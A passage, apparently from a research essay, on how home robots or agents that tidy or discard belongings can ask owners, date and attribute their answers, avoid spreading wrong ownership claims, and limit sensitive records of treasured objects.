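Setting the mug aside was worth 0.586, so asking is the better choice only if e is below about 2 per cent. Owners could easily be wrong more often than that. The Chicago grandfather, for example, wept over a snapshot but said he would not mind losing it. People may realise what an object meant to them only when they reach for it and find it gone. An agent can allow for this by keeping objects for a few weeks after the owner approves their disposal, and by telling the owner where they are.

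Feelings also change, so an agent should record when each answer was given. If someone gives permission to discard a former partner's letters in the week of the separation, the agent should not still act on it a year later. Hu and colleagues recommend that systems distinguish a remark about one occasion from a lasting preference, and let people inspect, correct and delete stored information. It is not enough for a system to confirm that it has remembered something. One participant objected, "What did you remember? I don't know what you remembered."

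One resident may also answer wrongly for another, and the agent can spread the error to other objects. When somebody tells COIN who owns an object, it treats the answer as certain, marks the object as settled, and can use the answer as evidence about similar and nearby objects. If Mary absent-mindedly claimed Tom's cup, COIN might also become more confident that the cup next to it was hers. An agent should record who gave each answer and, before an irreversible action, ask the person whose object it is. This would stop the agent from treating one resident's answer as everyone's, but it would not settle disputes between relatives or help people who cannot answer.

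A record of what people treasure is sensitive even if none of the objects is worth stealing. It can reveal a bereavement, a religion or an old love affair, and a vengeful former partner could use it to choose what to destroy. One participant in the EgoAsk study wanted the robot to process such information locally and not upload it to a company's databases. Local storage would not hide the record from other people in the home, and the owner may want to hide it from them most of all.

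The agent can reduce this risk by storing less. To protect a box of letters, it needs to know which box it is, whom to ask and perhaps when to ask again, but not who wrote the letters. An owner who wants even less on record could make a whole cupboard off limits, so the agent never learns which things inside matter.
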